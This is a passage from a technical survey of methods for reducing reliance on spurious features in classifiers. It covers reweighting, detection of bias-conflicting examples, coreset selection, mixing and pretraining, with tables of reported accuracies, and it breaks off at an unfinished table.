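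| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four-fifths of the conflicting images adds 17 to 26 points. Removing aligned images as well loses much of this gain, because the auxiliary model needs them to learn the spurious feature. The last row has the same share of conflicting images as the first and only a fifth of the data, but its results are better on all three datasets. One likely reason is that the auxiliary model cannot memorise the images that were removed.

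Lee and colleagues build the auxiliary training set without bias labels by using a vote. They train five networks for 500 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the main model, and keep an image if at least three of the five give its class label a probability of 0.99 or more. They use several networks because each picks up a different part of the spurious feature. On BFFHQ, heat maps suggest that one network relied mainly on the lips to predict gender and another on the hairstyle.

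| Dataset (1% share) | Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | LfF | LfF with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.4% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| BFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 98.4% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

The filter helps even on BAR, the dataset of action photographs, where it removes only half of the conflicting images. It also helps at higher shares of conflicting examples. At a 5% share on BFFHQ, plain Learning from Failure was less accurate than standard training (79.8% against 82.9%), but with the filter it reached 85.5%.

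Hu and colleagues instead reduce the influence of suspicious examples gradually. After each pass, their method, Echoes, halves the auxiliary model's weight on every example that model misclassified, except in classes with a high error rate, which it has probably not learned yet. The main model uses the inverse of these weights, rebalanced so that all classes count equally. Before rebalancing, an example whose weight was halved ten times has 1,024 times the weight in the main model of one whose weight was never halved.

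Hu and colleagues also varied the factor by which an example's weight is multiplied after each error. A factor close to 0, which nearly removes an example after one error, lowered both average and worst-group accuracy because too little data was left. A factor close to 1 gave low worst-group accuracy, as in standard training.

Echoes raised worst-group accuracy from 36.0% to 58.7% on detecting smiles in CelebA, where gender and age were both spurious features and each aligned with the label in 95% of the training images. The average accuracy loss when gender contradicted the label shrank from 41.0 to 7.3 points. But the average accuracy over all groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%, so the gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell on the easier groups. On UrbanCars, both accuracies improved, with worst-group accuracy rising from 19.2% to 48.5%.

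### How accurate is the detection?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, measured detection separately from its effect on the main model. They use two standard quantities:

- Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that really are bias-conflicting.
- Recall is the fraction of bias-conflicting examples that the method flags.

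They also propose their own detector, which trains two auxiliary networks on examples that both are confident about. If only one network is confident about an example, that network has probably memorised it, so the method reverses the usual training step to undo this. The final score is an average over all passes through the data, so there is no need to choose when to stop training.

The table compares methods by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking of the examples would score 100%.

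| Source of the score | Colored MNIST (2% share) | CelebA (1% share) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network after training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Generalised loss, as in LfF | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Generalised loss, averaged over passes | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| Two networks, averaged over passes | 98.8% | 67.6% |

Most of the improvement on Colored MNIST comes from averaging alone. Detecting bias-conflicting examples remains much harder in photographs. At the threshold that Zhao and colleagues use, the best detector has a precision of 79% and a recall of 50% on CelebA, so it misses half of the bias-conflicting images. On Waterbirds, the figures are 78% and 65%.

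A detector that finds too few of the bias-conflicting examples can leave the main model less accurate than standard training would. Zhao and colleagues compared detectors on Colored MNIST with a 2% share of conflicting examples, using thresholds that gave every detector a precision above 90%. Standard training reached an unbiased accuracy of 73.6%. The main model reached 89.5% when the detector's recall was 84.8%, but only 58.9% when recall was 2.2%, or about 26 of the 1,200 conflicting images. With so low a recall, training gives great weight to those few images and treats the other conflicting ones as if they were aligned.

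Low precision seems less harmful. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for bias-conflicting examples using a network that has finished training and fits nearly all its training images. Kumar blurs each Waterbirds training image and flags it if the network's prediction changes, assuming that blurring removes the fine details the network needs to classify a memorised image but leaves the background of an ordinary image recognisable.

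This flags 70% of the bias-conflicting images and only 6% of the aligned ones. But there are 19 times as many aligned images, so 293 of the 462 flagged images are actually aligned. Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and trains a new network, sampling all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% from sampling the true groups equally often.

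Kumar found that bias-conflicting images make up about 22% of the images drawn with this sampling, compared with 5% in the original data and 50% when the true labels are used. Most of the gain therefore came with less than half the share of bias-conflicting images in a fully balanced mix, which may be why the mistakes mattered so little.

The result comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur. The baseline is also weak, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with carefully tuned standard training, about the same as Kumar's network with true labels.

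### Using distance instead of errors

*Let Samples Speak* flags an example if its internal features in an ordinary trained network are closer to the average for another class than to the average for its own. The method uses no auxiliary model.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that the core feature is +1 or −1, that the spurious feature is +B or −B, and that c is the bias-conflicting share. The average of the positive class is then 1 for the core feature and (1 − 2c) · B for the spurious one, and the average of the negative class is the opposite. A bias-conflicting positive example has the values 1 and −B. Its core feature draws it towards its own class with a strength of 1, and its spurious feature draws it towards the other class with a strength of (1 − 2c) · B². It lies closer to the wrong average if

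(1 − 2c) · B² > 1

At a 5% share, B must be above 1.05, so the spurious feature need only be slightly stronger than the core feature. At a 40% share, B must be above 2.2. If B is too low, the method flags nothing and leaves the class unchanged, which should make it safer on mildly biased data than methods that always upweight something.

The method uses the examples it finds to estimate where the centre of each class would lie in unbiased data, rather than reweighting them. It does this by averaging the flagged and unflagged parts of the class with equal weight. It then learns to rescale the network's features so that examples move towards these centres, and fine-tunes the classifier on the rescaled features. This takes a few minutes and adds about 20 points of worst-group accuracy on average over standard training, though the baselines were the lightly tuned ones discussed earlier.

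### How large should the weight be?

A developer without labels also has to decide how much weight to give the suspected examples. Han and colleagues derive it from an objective, which is to minimise the larger of two average losses, one on the bias-aligned examples and one on the bias-conflicting ones. As long as the conflicting loss is larger, only the conflicting examples count, so each example's weight should be proportional to the probability that it is bias-conflicting. Han and colleagues estimate this as 1 − p, where p is the auxiliary model's probability for the correct label:

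probability of drawing example i = (1 − pᵢ)/Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

This removes the upweighting factor, but the result depends on how confident the auxiliary model is. Suppose 1% of examples are bias-conflicting and the auxiliary model gives their labels a probability of 0.05.

| Auxiliary model's p on aligned examples | Bias-conflicting share of the draws |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

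All three auxiliary models classify the aligned examples correctly, but they lead to very different training sets. Han and colleagues therefore adjust the model's confidence with a temperature setting, which the developer has to choose.

Under this derivation, a perfect auxiliary model would give the aligned examples no weight, and the main model would train only on the rare conflicting ones. That is right only while the loss on the conflicting examples is larger than the loss on the aligned ones. To ensure this at the start of training, Han and colleagues initialise the main model as a copy of the auxiliary one. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting examples, this step alone raised unbiased accuracy from 66.1% to 89.1%. Adding the generalised loss and random changes to the images raised it to 97.5%. The image changes include random shifts in colour, which weaken the spurious feature directly,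 so not all of the last gain is due to better weights.

Giving too much weight to examples suspected of being bias-conflicting lowers accuracy on the majority. On CivilComments, Han and colleagues' method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 69.3% for JTT, but its average accuracy is only 82.9%, compared with 91.1% for JTT.

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, object that developers usually tune such weights on labelled data, and propose a formula that needs no tuning. They train an auxiliary model on a random 10% of the data, keep the half of each class that it is most confident about, and train a new auxiliary model on those examples. The class that this model predicts, s, serves as an estimate of the spurious feature. An example with label y then gets the weight

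P(s)/P(s | y)

This method uses Schrouff and colleagues' joint balancing, but with a predicted spurious feature instead of a labelled one. If the predictions were perfect on Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and a waterbird on water 0.27, before a further step that balances the classes. On two-class tasks, Zhao and Zhang report results similar to those of methods that use group labels. The formula has no factor that could be set too high, but errors in the predicted feature s lead directly to wrong weights.

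Any fixed weight also loses its effect as a large network memorises the rare examples. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, gradient alignment, recalculates the weight for every batch. It multiplies the loss on the aligned examples by

r = Σ_conflicting (1 − p)/(γ · Σ_aligned (1 − p))

Here p is the main model's probability for the correct label, and γ is a constant between 1 and 2. When the network has memorised the conflicting examples, the numerator is close to zero, so the aligned examples lose their influence too. On Colored MNIST at a 1% share, a network trained with fixed weights peaked at 84.2% and ended at 67.4%. A network trained with gradient alignment and the same detector peaked at 86.4% and ended at 84.6%.

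### Very few exceptions, or no bias

Zhao and colleagues also tested Colored MNIST with far fewer bias-conflicting images than the usual benchmarks contain. Both reweighting methods used the true labels, so the results show how well reweighting can work when detection is perfect.

| Bias-conflicting images | Share | Standard training | Fixed weights | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.3% | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
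| 60 | 0.1% | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

Thirty bias-conflicting images, only about three per digit, raise accuracy to almost 54% if the example weights keep adapting. Without any bias-conflicting images, reweighting cannot help because there are none to upweight.

The few bias-conflicting images also contain little variety. Zhao and colleagues partly made up for this by also training the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, which it can learn from the bias-aligned images too. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, this raised their method's accuracy from 34.3% to 44.5%.

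At the other extreme, they tested digits whose colours were random. Standard training reached 97.8% accuracy, their method 96.8% and Learning from Failure 95.1%. Kuang and colleagues found a far larger loss of 24 points for Learning from Failure on unbiased digits. The results may differ partly because training stopped at different points, since the method's accuracy can change a lot during training.

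### Do these methods really work without labels?

Zhao and colleagues report each method's unbiased accuracy both at its best point during training and at the end.

| Dataset | Method | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (5% share) | Standard training | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| | LfF | 88.2% | 78.0% |
| | Zhao and colleagues | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| CelebA (1% share) | Standard training | 77.4% | 71.0% |
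| | LfF | 84.4% | 61.0% |
| | Zhao and colleagues | 89.5% | 87.4% |

At its best point in training, Learning from Failure beats standard training on both datasets. At the end of training, it is 7 points worse on Colored MNIST and 10 points worse on CelebA. Finding the best point requires an unbiased set of labelled examples, which a developer in this situation lacks. Lee and colleagues report the best accuracy on the unbiased test set, so their figures are also optimistic. Hu and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training.

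Kumar raises a related objection to methods such as JTT that detect bias-conflicting examples early in training. Researchers must choose when to detect these examples, and they usually do so using group-labelled validation data. Other settings can also depend on knowledge of the bias. Zhao and colleagues set their detector's confidence threshold to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the dataset, while Lee and colleagues use the same settings for every dataset.

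Labelling a small validation set takes much less work than labelling the whole training set. But a developer who has such a set could also use it to retrain the final layer of an ordinary network, an approach that reached 92.9% on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. That retraining is the fairer baseline for any method that needs validation labels for tuning.

### Hard and mislabelled examples

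An auxiliary model can misclassify an example for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature. When Zhao and colleagues trained on digits with random colours, their detector tended to flag images that were hard to read. Upweighting these images lowered accuracy by only one point, because their labels were correct.

Mislabelled examples are a more serious problem. Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn both bias-conflicting examples and examples with random labels late. If someone labels a sparrow in a forest "waterbird", its background contradicts its label, and the auxiliary model cannot distinguish it from a real waterbird in a forest. Some of the techniques in Zhao and colleagues' detector come from research on wrong labels, where the aim is to keep the network from learning the suspicious examples, whereas here the main model learns more from them.

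Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 images, of which 1% are bias-conflicting, and a random 1% of all images have the wrong label. A detector that flags every image whose background contradicts its label would flag 99 correctly labelled bias-conflicting images and 99 mislabelled aligned ones. If the flagged images then received half of the total weight, about a quarter of the total weight would go to mislabelled images. The rarer the bias-conflicting examples are, the larger the share of flagged images that are mislabelled, so labelling errors matter most on the datasets where these methods otherwise gain most.

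Checking the flagged images by hand would remove most of these errors. Kumar's method flags 462 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, so a person would have to check fewer than one in ten and would find 169 of the 240 bias-conflicting images.

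## Can selecting or generating data produce a better mix?

A well-chosen subset, even one with a tenth of the data, can raise the bias-conflicting share enough for training on it to match methods that need group labels. But choosing examples by difficulty can backfire, because an example can be hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature. Generated examples help most when real bias-conflicting ones are very rare, though most of their content comes from images already in the training set.

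### How a difficulty score changes the share

Developers sometimes train on a subset of a large dataset to save time and computing power. A subset chosen to preserve accuracy is called a coreset. Most selection methods score each example by how difficult or unusual it is, then keep the examples from some part of the ranking.

Such a score can separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples unintentionally. A common one, EL2N, is the distance between a partly trained network's predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others:

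EL2N = ‖p − y‖₂

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has learned only the backgrounds, and assigns 95% probability to the kind of bird that usually appears on each. A waterbird on water then gets a difficulty score of 0.07, and a waterbird on land gets 1.34. Bias-conflicting images, such as the waterbird on land, get the high scores, so keeping only the easiest images discards them and keeping the hardest selects them.

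Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five scores on ten image and text datasets. They measure the bias of a subset by its strongest link between a class y and a spurious value a:

bias level = max P(a | y)/P(a)

In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds appear on water, which gives a bias level of 3.67. The bias level also depends on class sizes. A random 10% subset of Waterbirds with classes of equal size has a bias level of only 1.87, although random selection within each class keeps the bias-conflicting share at about 5%. For two equally biased classes of equal size, the bias level is 2(1 − c), where c is the bias-conflicting share.

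Dharmasiri and colleagues selected 10% of the images from the version of UrbanCars in which the spurious feature is an object placed in the scene. The bias level was 2.0 when they selected the easiest images by EL2N, 1.92 when they selected at random and 1.54 when they selected the hardest. By the formula above, these levels correspond to bias-conflicting shares of about 0%, 4% and 23%.

Scores based on a pretrained network's features changed the mix much less. These scores measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class or of a cluster of similar images. With one such score, the bias level in UrbanCars stayed at 1.92 or 1.93 whichever part of the ranking the researchers kept. On Colored MNIST, where colour dominates the image, these scores did pick out the bias-conflicting digits.

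Pruning methods designed for average accuracy can therefore introduce bias that their users don't notice. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) also found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

### Is a less biased subset always better?

A lower bias level did not reliably make networks more robust. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of networks that Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on subsets chosen by EL2N. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

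| Dataset | 40% of data: easiest | Random | Hardest | 5% of data: easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 30.2% | 58.2% | 74.6% | 24.8% | 44.7% | 31.9% |
| MetaShift | 58.6% | 73.8% | 78.5% | 50.3% | 55.4% | 6.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.2% | 77.4% | 63.0% | 29.6% | 66.6% | 7.2% |
| CelebA | 79.0% | 58.9% | 38.3% | 80.6% | 47.2% | 40.0% |

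Training on the hardest 40% of examples gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on a random 40% in six of the ten datasets, and lower in three. At 5%, the hardest examples gave higher worst-group accuracy in only two datasets and lower in seven, although small subsets of hard examples had the lowest bias levels.

One reason is that mislabelled and very unusual examples also get the highest scores. On CivilComments, the network trained on the hardest 5% of examples had an average accuracy of 11%, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two classes. It had apparently learned the opposite of the usual relationship between text and label, as we would expect if its training set was mostly exceptions and errors.

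To separate difficulty from bias, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars with identical group sizes but different images. Choosing the hardest images within each group gave worst-group accuracy no higher than choosing images at random. In small subsets, leaving out the hardest 3% of examples often helped, even though it raised the bias level.

CelebA is an exception for a different reason. A class-balanced 40% subset has room for more blond people than the dataset contains, so every policy keeps all the blond men, and the policies differ only in which non-blond people they keep. The hardest of these probably have light hair, and training on them would make the network less likely to label anyone blond.

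Dharmasiri and colleagues drew random subsets of Waterbirds, balancing the groups as far as possible without repeating any images. A subset with 5% of the data has about 116 bias-conflicting images, which make up 48% of it. A subset with 60% of the data has all 240, but they make up only 8%. Worst-group accuracy was 89.0% after training on the smaller subset and 77.6% after training on the larger one, so doubling the number of bias-conflicting images did not make up for their lower share.

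### Hard examples can also teach the shortcut

Keeping hard examples can increase reliance on a spurious feature if those examples contain it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, drew a line through the centre of 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set). They then drew the same line on test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

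Almost none of the test images were misclassified when the 100 training images had the easiest objects, but almost all were when they had the hardest. With the easiest objects, the network began to use the line early in training but later stopped. Using the line does little to reduce the loss if the network can already recognise the object, but it may be the easiest way to reduce the loss when the object is hard.

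In both cases, no training image contradicted the rule that a line indicates the first class, so there were no bias-conflicting examples that could have corrected it. Yet the results were completely different. How useful the shortcut is therefore depends on which bias-aligned examples contain it, as well as on how many bias-conflicting examples there are.

Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern when they trained a network to identify gender in CelebA. In the training data, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Discarding the hardest tenth of the men with glasses substantially improved accuracy on women with glasses, but discarding as many as 97% of them, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement.

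Discarding the hardest examples in each class requires no labels for the spurious feature, and it worked when that feature was weak. But when the feature is strong, as in Waterbirds, the hardest examples are mostly bias-conflicting, so discarding them would make the bias worse. For such data, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and discard only hard bias-aligned examples. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 89.1% and 68.9% for random group subsampling in Idrissi and colleagues' tests. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

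Discarding the examples that contain a spurious pattern may not help once a network has trained on them. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), the researchers trained networks for 70 passes over data with a rare spurious pattern, then removed every example that contained it and continued training for 70 more passes. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

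### Ranking examples by how spurious they are

One way to avoid confusing the two kinds of difficulty is to rank examples by how strongly their spurious features support the label. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) assumes a symmetry between hardness and spuriosity, meaning that the fewer spurious features an example has, the harder it is to learn. Under this assumption, the order in which a network learns the examples ranks them from most to least spurious.

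In practice, standard training does not follow this order closely, because easy features interfere with the learning of harder ones. Sebra therefore changes training in two ways:

1. Once the network gives an example's correct label a high enough probability, the example receives a rank and leaves the training set.
2. Each remaining example receives the weight u = p^(1/β), where p is the probability of its correct label and β is a constant. Easier examples therefore count more.

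If L = −ln p is the loss on an example, this weight minimises

u · L + β(u · ln u − u)

The first term favours low weights on hard examples, and the second prevents all weights from falling to zero. Kappiyath and colleagues describe the formula as a conservation law, but its value at the minimum is −βu, which differs between examples.

They tested the ranking on UrbanCars and on a CelebA task with two spurious features, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true order and about 0 for a random order. On UrbanCars, the order from standard training scored 0.12 and Sebra scored 0.85. Removing learned examples alone raised the score to 0.79, so most of the improvement came from that step.

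Kappiyath and colleagues then trained a network to produce similar internal features for images that share a class but differ in rank. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 73.8%, compared with 33.2% for standard training and 75.7% for group DRO, which used labels for both spurious features. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.0% to 65.3%, which is higher than the 58.7% that Hu and colleagues reported for Echoes on the same task. The methods that trained without group labels still used a small labelled validation set for tuning.

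The assumed symmetry is unlikely to hold for weak spurious features. In Mulchandani and Kim's experiments, images with a weak spurious feature were spread evenly from easiest to hardest, so an image's difficulty was little help in predicting whether it contained the feature.

### Scoring the bird and the background separately

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give each example two difficulty scores, one for its spurious feature and one for its core feature. Their method has four steps:

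1. Train an auxiliary biased model for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass through the data, give every example the weight exp(−loss/median loss), so that the easiest examples count most.
2. Freeze this model and train a second network whose scores are added to the logarithm of the first model's probabilities.
3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures spurious difficulty and the second core difficulty.
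4. Split the examples into two clusters by their losses under the biased model. Fill the subset from the cluster with high losses first, then add examples from the other cluster according to their core difficulty.

The second step works because the biased model already accounts for the background. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to the class associated with the background. Before the second network has learned anything, the combined loss is 0.05 on a bias-aligned image and 3.0 on a bias-conflicting one. Learning the background again would hardly reduce the loss, so the second network has to learn about the bird.

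For subsets of at least 40% of the data, the last step selects the bias-aligned examples with the easiest core features, in line with Mulchandani and Kim's findings. For smaller subsets, it draws evenly from 50 levels of core difficulty to preserve variety. On Colored MNIST, it selects the easiest examples at every subset size.

The table shows worst-group accuracies. "Standard" means training on all the data with the classes weighted equally, and the last three columns use 10% of the data. The group-balanced subset is chosen using true group labels. It contains as many bias-conflicting examples as possible, and the rest are random bias-aligned ones.

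| Dataset | Standard | Group DRO | Random 10% | Group-balanced 10% | Fazla and Hashemi, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.4% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 58.7% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 74.1% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 71.3% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the method does about as well as the group-balanced subset, so the gain comes mainly from finding the bias-conflicting images. Keeping 10% of the data also suits these datasets. Bias-conflicting images make up 5% of each, so a 10% subset that includes all of them is exactly half bias-conflicting. Larger subsets have a smaller share. With 80% of Waterbirds, the share is at most 6%, and worst-group accuracy drops to 83.7%.

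With 10% of the MetaShift data, Fazla and Hashemi's method beats the group-balanced subset partly because that baseline is poor. More than 10% of the MetaShift images are bias-conflicting, so they fill the whole group-balanced subset and reverse the correlation. With 20% of the data, the group-balanced subset does better (80.8% versus 76.9%).

Colored MNIST gives the best evidence that core difficulty matters. When Fazla and Hashemi replaced their clusters with true group labels, choosing bias-aligned digits by core difficulty gave 88.3%, compared with 71.7% for choosing them at random. The random result varied by about 14 points between runs, but their method was still 11 points ahead at 20% of the data, where the random result varied less.

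Training on a tenth of the data doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because Fazla and Hashemi keep the number of training steps constant. A network therefore passes through the Waterbirds subset 3,000 times instead of 300. Computing the scores takes an additional 1.1 times as much computation as standard training. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also falls from 98.0% to 92.8%. However, other developers can reuse the chosen subset, and subsets chosen with one type of network also improved three other types.

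### Mixing contradicting pairs

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) blends images to create additional bias-conflicting ones, whereas selection is limited to those already in the dataset. It builds on mixup, a standard technique that takes a weighted average of two random images and of their labels.

Random pairs are of little use for this purpose because only about 2% of them include a bias-conflicting image when such images make up 1% of the data. SelecMix therefore selects contradicting pairs, which have either the same label but different spurious features or different labels but similar spurious features.

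Suppose that the starting image is a gull over the ocean. Its partner could be a gull in a forest or a sparrow over the ocean, both of which are bias-conflicting. The new image is

new image = λ · starting image + (1 − λ) · partner

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The partner therefore contributes 75% of the image on average, and the new image takes the partner's label.

Hwang and colleagues find such pairs without bias labels by training an auxiliary network to place images of the same class close together. Its loss gives more weight to pairs that are already close, which strengthens the network's reliance on easy-to-learn features. SelecMix then pairs each starting image with either the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of another class.

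The table compares accuracy for standard training, Learning from Failure (LfF), DFA and SelecMix. DFA learns to separate core from spurious features inside the network, then swaps the spurious ones between examples.

| Dataset | Share | Standard | LfF | DFA | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| | 2% | 65.4% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| | 1% | 50.5% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% |
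| | 0.5% | 35.7% | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| | 2% | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 47.7% |
| | 1% | 26.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 41.9% |
| | 0.5% | 23.3% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 71.6% |

SelecMix's lead over Learning from Failure, which only reweights existing images, grows as bias-conflicting images become rarer. On Colored MNIST, the lead is 2 points at a 5% share and 7 points at 0.5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it grows from 3 to 9 points.

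Part of this gain comes from better detection. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a 1% share, Learning from Failure alone reached 33.5% accuracy. Adding SelecMix with pairs chosen by Learning from Failure's own biased model raised this to 38.1%, and using the new auxiliary network raised it to 43.7%. Blending and better detection each added about five points. Plain mixup with random pairs lowered accuracy to 26.3%.

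In learned augmentation, a model learns how to change the training examples. One such method, DFA, works fairly well on coloured digits, where colour is easy to separate from the digit, but does worse than Learning from Failure on faces. Other methods train an image generator to produce bias-conflicting pictures. Hwang and colleagues argue that both approaches are difficult to apply to real photographs because they depend on separating core and spurious features correctly.

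If the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, SelecMix's auxiliary network will choose the wrong pairs. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method could then increase the bias.

### Small datasets

Reweighting is especially likely to cause memorisation when the whole dataset is small. Arora and Mazumder, in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, trained networks on only 3,000 images from Colored MNIST. Standard training reached 39.5%, 43.7% and 58.7% accuracy at bias-conflicting shares of 1%, 2% and 5%. Nam and colleagues used 60,000 images at the same shares and got accuracies 11 to 19 points higher, so the number of images matters even when the share is constant.

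The share of bias-conflicting images also matters. Accuracy was 58.7% on the small dataset, which has 150 of these images at a 5% share, but 35.3% on the full dataset, which has 300 at a 0.5% share. These results come from two studies, though both used simple networks of the same general kind.

Arora and Mazumder's method trains a biased network and a main network together and weights examples as Learning from Failure does. In each batch, it treats the 5% or 10% of images with the highest weights as bias-conflicting and blends them with other images of the same class. The blended images receive their own weights, so a blended image that the biased network still classifies easily has less influence on the main network.

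With 5,000 images from Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% of them bias-conflicting, Arora and Mazumder's blending method was 10.4 points more accurate than standard training and 9.1 points more accurate than Learning from Failure. They also pretrained their network to predict how far an image had been rotated. Zhao and colleagues gained about 10 points from a similar task, so some of the improvement may come from the pretraining rather than the blending.

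### When does a new example add information?

Repeating an old photograph changes only its weight, while a new one has details that the network hasn't memorised. In the earlier calculation, about 250 of 1,000 irrelevant features happened to be the same in all three positive examples. Repeating those examples leaves all 250 chance correlations in place, but adding one new, independent example removes about half of them.

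Blended images fall somewhere in between. Consider a linear model with margins m₁ and m₂ on two training images, and a blend with 75% of the first image and the first image's label. The margin on the blend is

- 0.75 · m₁ + 0.25 · m₂ if the two images have the same label
- 0.75 · m₁ − 0.25 · m₂ if they have different labels

If both original margins are at least 1, the first expression is also at least 1. A blend of two images from the same class therefore adds no new requirement to a max-margin classifier, just as a repeated image adds none. A blend across classes does add a requirement, because if m₂ is 1, the margin on the first image must rise to 1.67 for the blend to have a margin of 1. When the first image is bias-conflicting, the model must therefore fit it with a larger margin, and this effect doesn't fade with training as the effect of a larger weight does.

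Blending within a class also helps deep networks, which are not linear. On Colored MNIST with a 0.5% share of bias-conflicting images, blending within a class raised accuracy from 35.7% to 58.5%, and blending across classes raised it to 71.2%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, blending within a class worked slightly better than blending across classes. Both methods also make the network train on bias-conflicting images more often, so these gains don't come only from new content.

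A generator that could change the spurious feature and nothing else would add many more distinct bias-conflicting examples. In Colored MNIST at a 0.5% share, recolouring 7s from their usual colour to green would raise the number of green 7s from about three to thousands, all with different shapes. The shapes would come from the bias-aligned images, but the developer or the generator would have to supply the knowledge that colour doesn't matter. If the generator changes the digit as well as the colour, the label will be wrong.

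### New artefacts

Generated images can also introduce a new spurious feature. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 generated images of waterbirds on land to Waterbirds. If the generator leaves a faint trace in each one, 47% of the waterbirds will have the trace and none of the landbirds will. The network could learn the trace instead of the bird. Le and colleagues' pasted skin patches may have had this effect, and Mulchandani and Kim's experiment shows that a mark on 100 images can be enough to cause it. The risk is probably greatest when generation also blurs the object, since their network relied on the mark when the object was hard to recognise.

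Traces of editing don't help a model identify the class if they are equally common in every class, as in Waterbirds, where every bird is pasted onto its background. A developer can aim for the same balance by running images from all groups through the generator, including those that don't need a new background. Testing on real bias-conflicting images is still necessary, because a generated test set would contain the same traces and could hide a model's reliance on them.

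## How does pretraining change the number of counterexamples needed?

A language model pretrained on more text usually needs fewer counterexamples (the language-model term for bias-conflicting examples) before it stops relying on a spurious feature. In one set of experiments, models pretrained on 10 million words needed between 30 and 100 counterexamples in a training set of 10,000 sentences, while a model pretrained on about 30 billion words sometimes needed none. The reduction depends on how easily the model can extract the core feature. If the core feature is hard to extract, even a large pretrained model may need thousands of examples to learn it.

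### Learning a feature and learning to use it

RoBERTa, a language model Facebook released in 2019, learns by filling in hidden words in ordinary text. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 versions from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which learned from about 30 billion words.

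They then fine-tuned all 13 models on tasks that require sorting sentences into two classes. In each task, the core feature is linguistic and the spurious feature is on the surface of the sentence. The four linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", and a grammatical construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The five surface features are the sentence's length, its capitalisation as a title, "the" as its first word, "the" anywhere in it, and "the" before "a". Pairing every linguistic feature with every surface feature gives 20 tasks. These sentences come from one of them:

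| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? (core) | Contains "the"? (spurious) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
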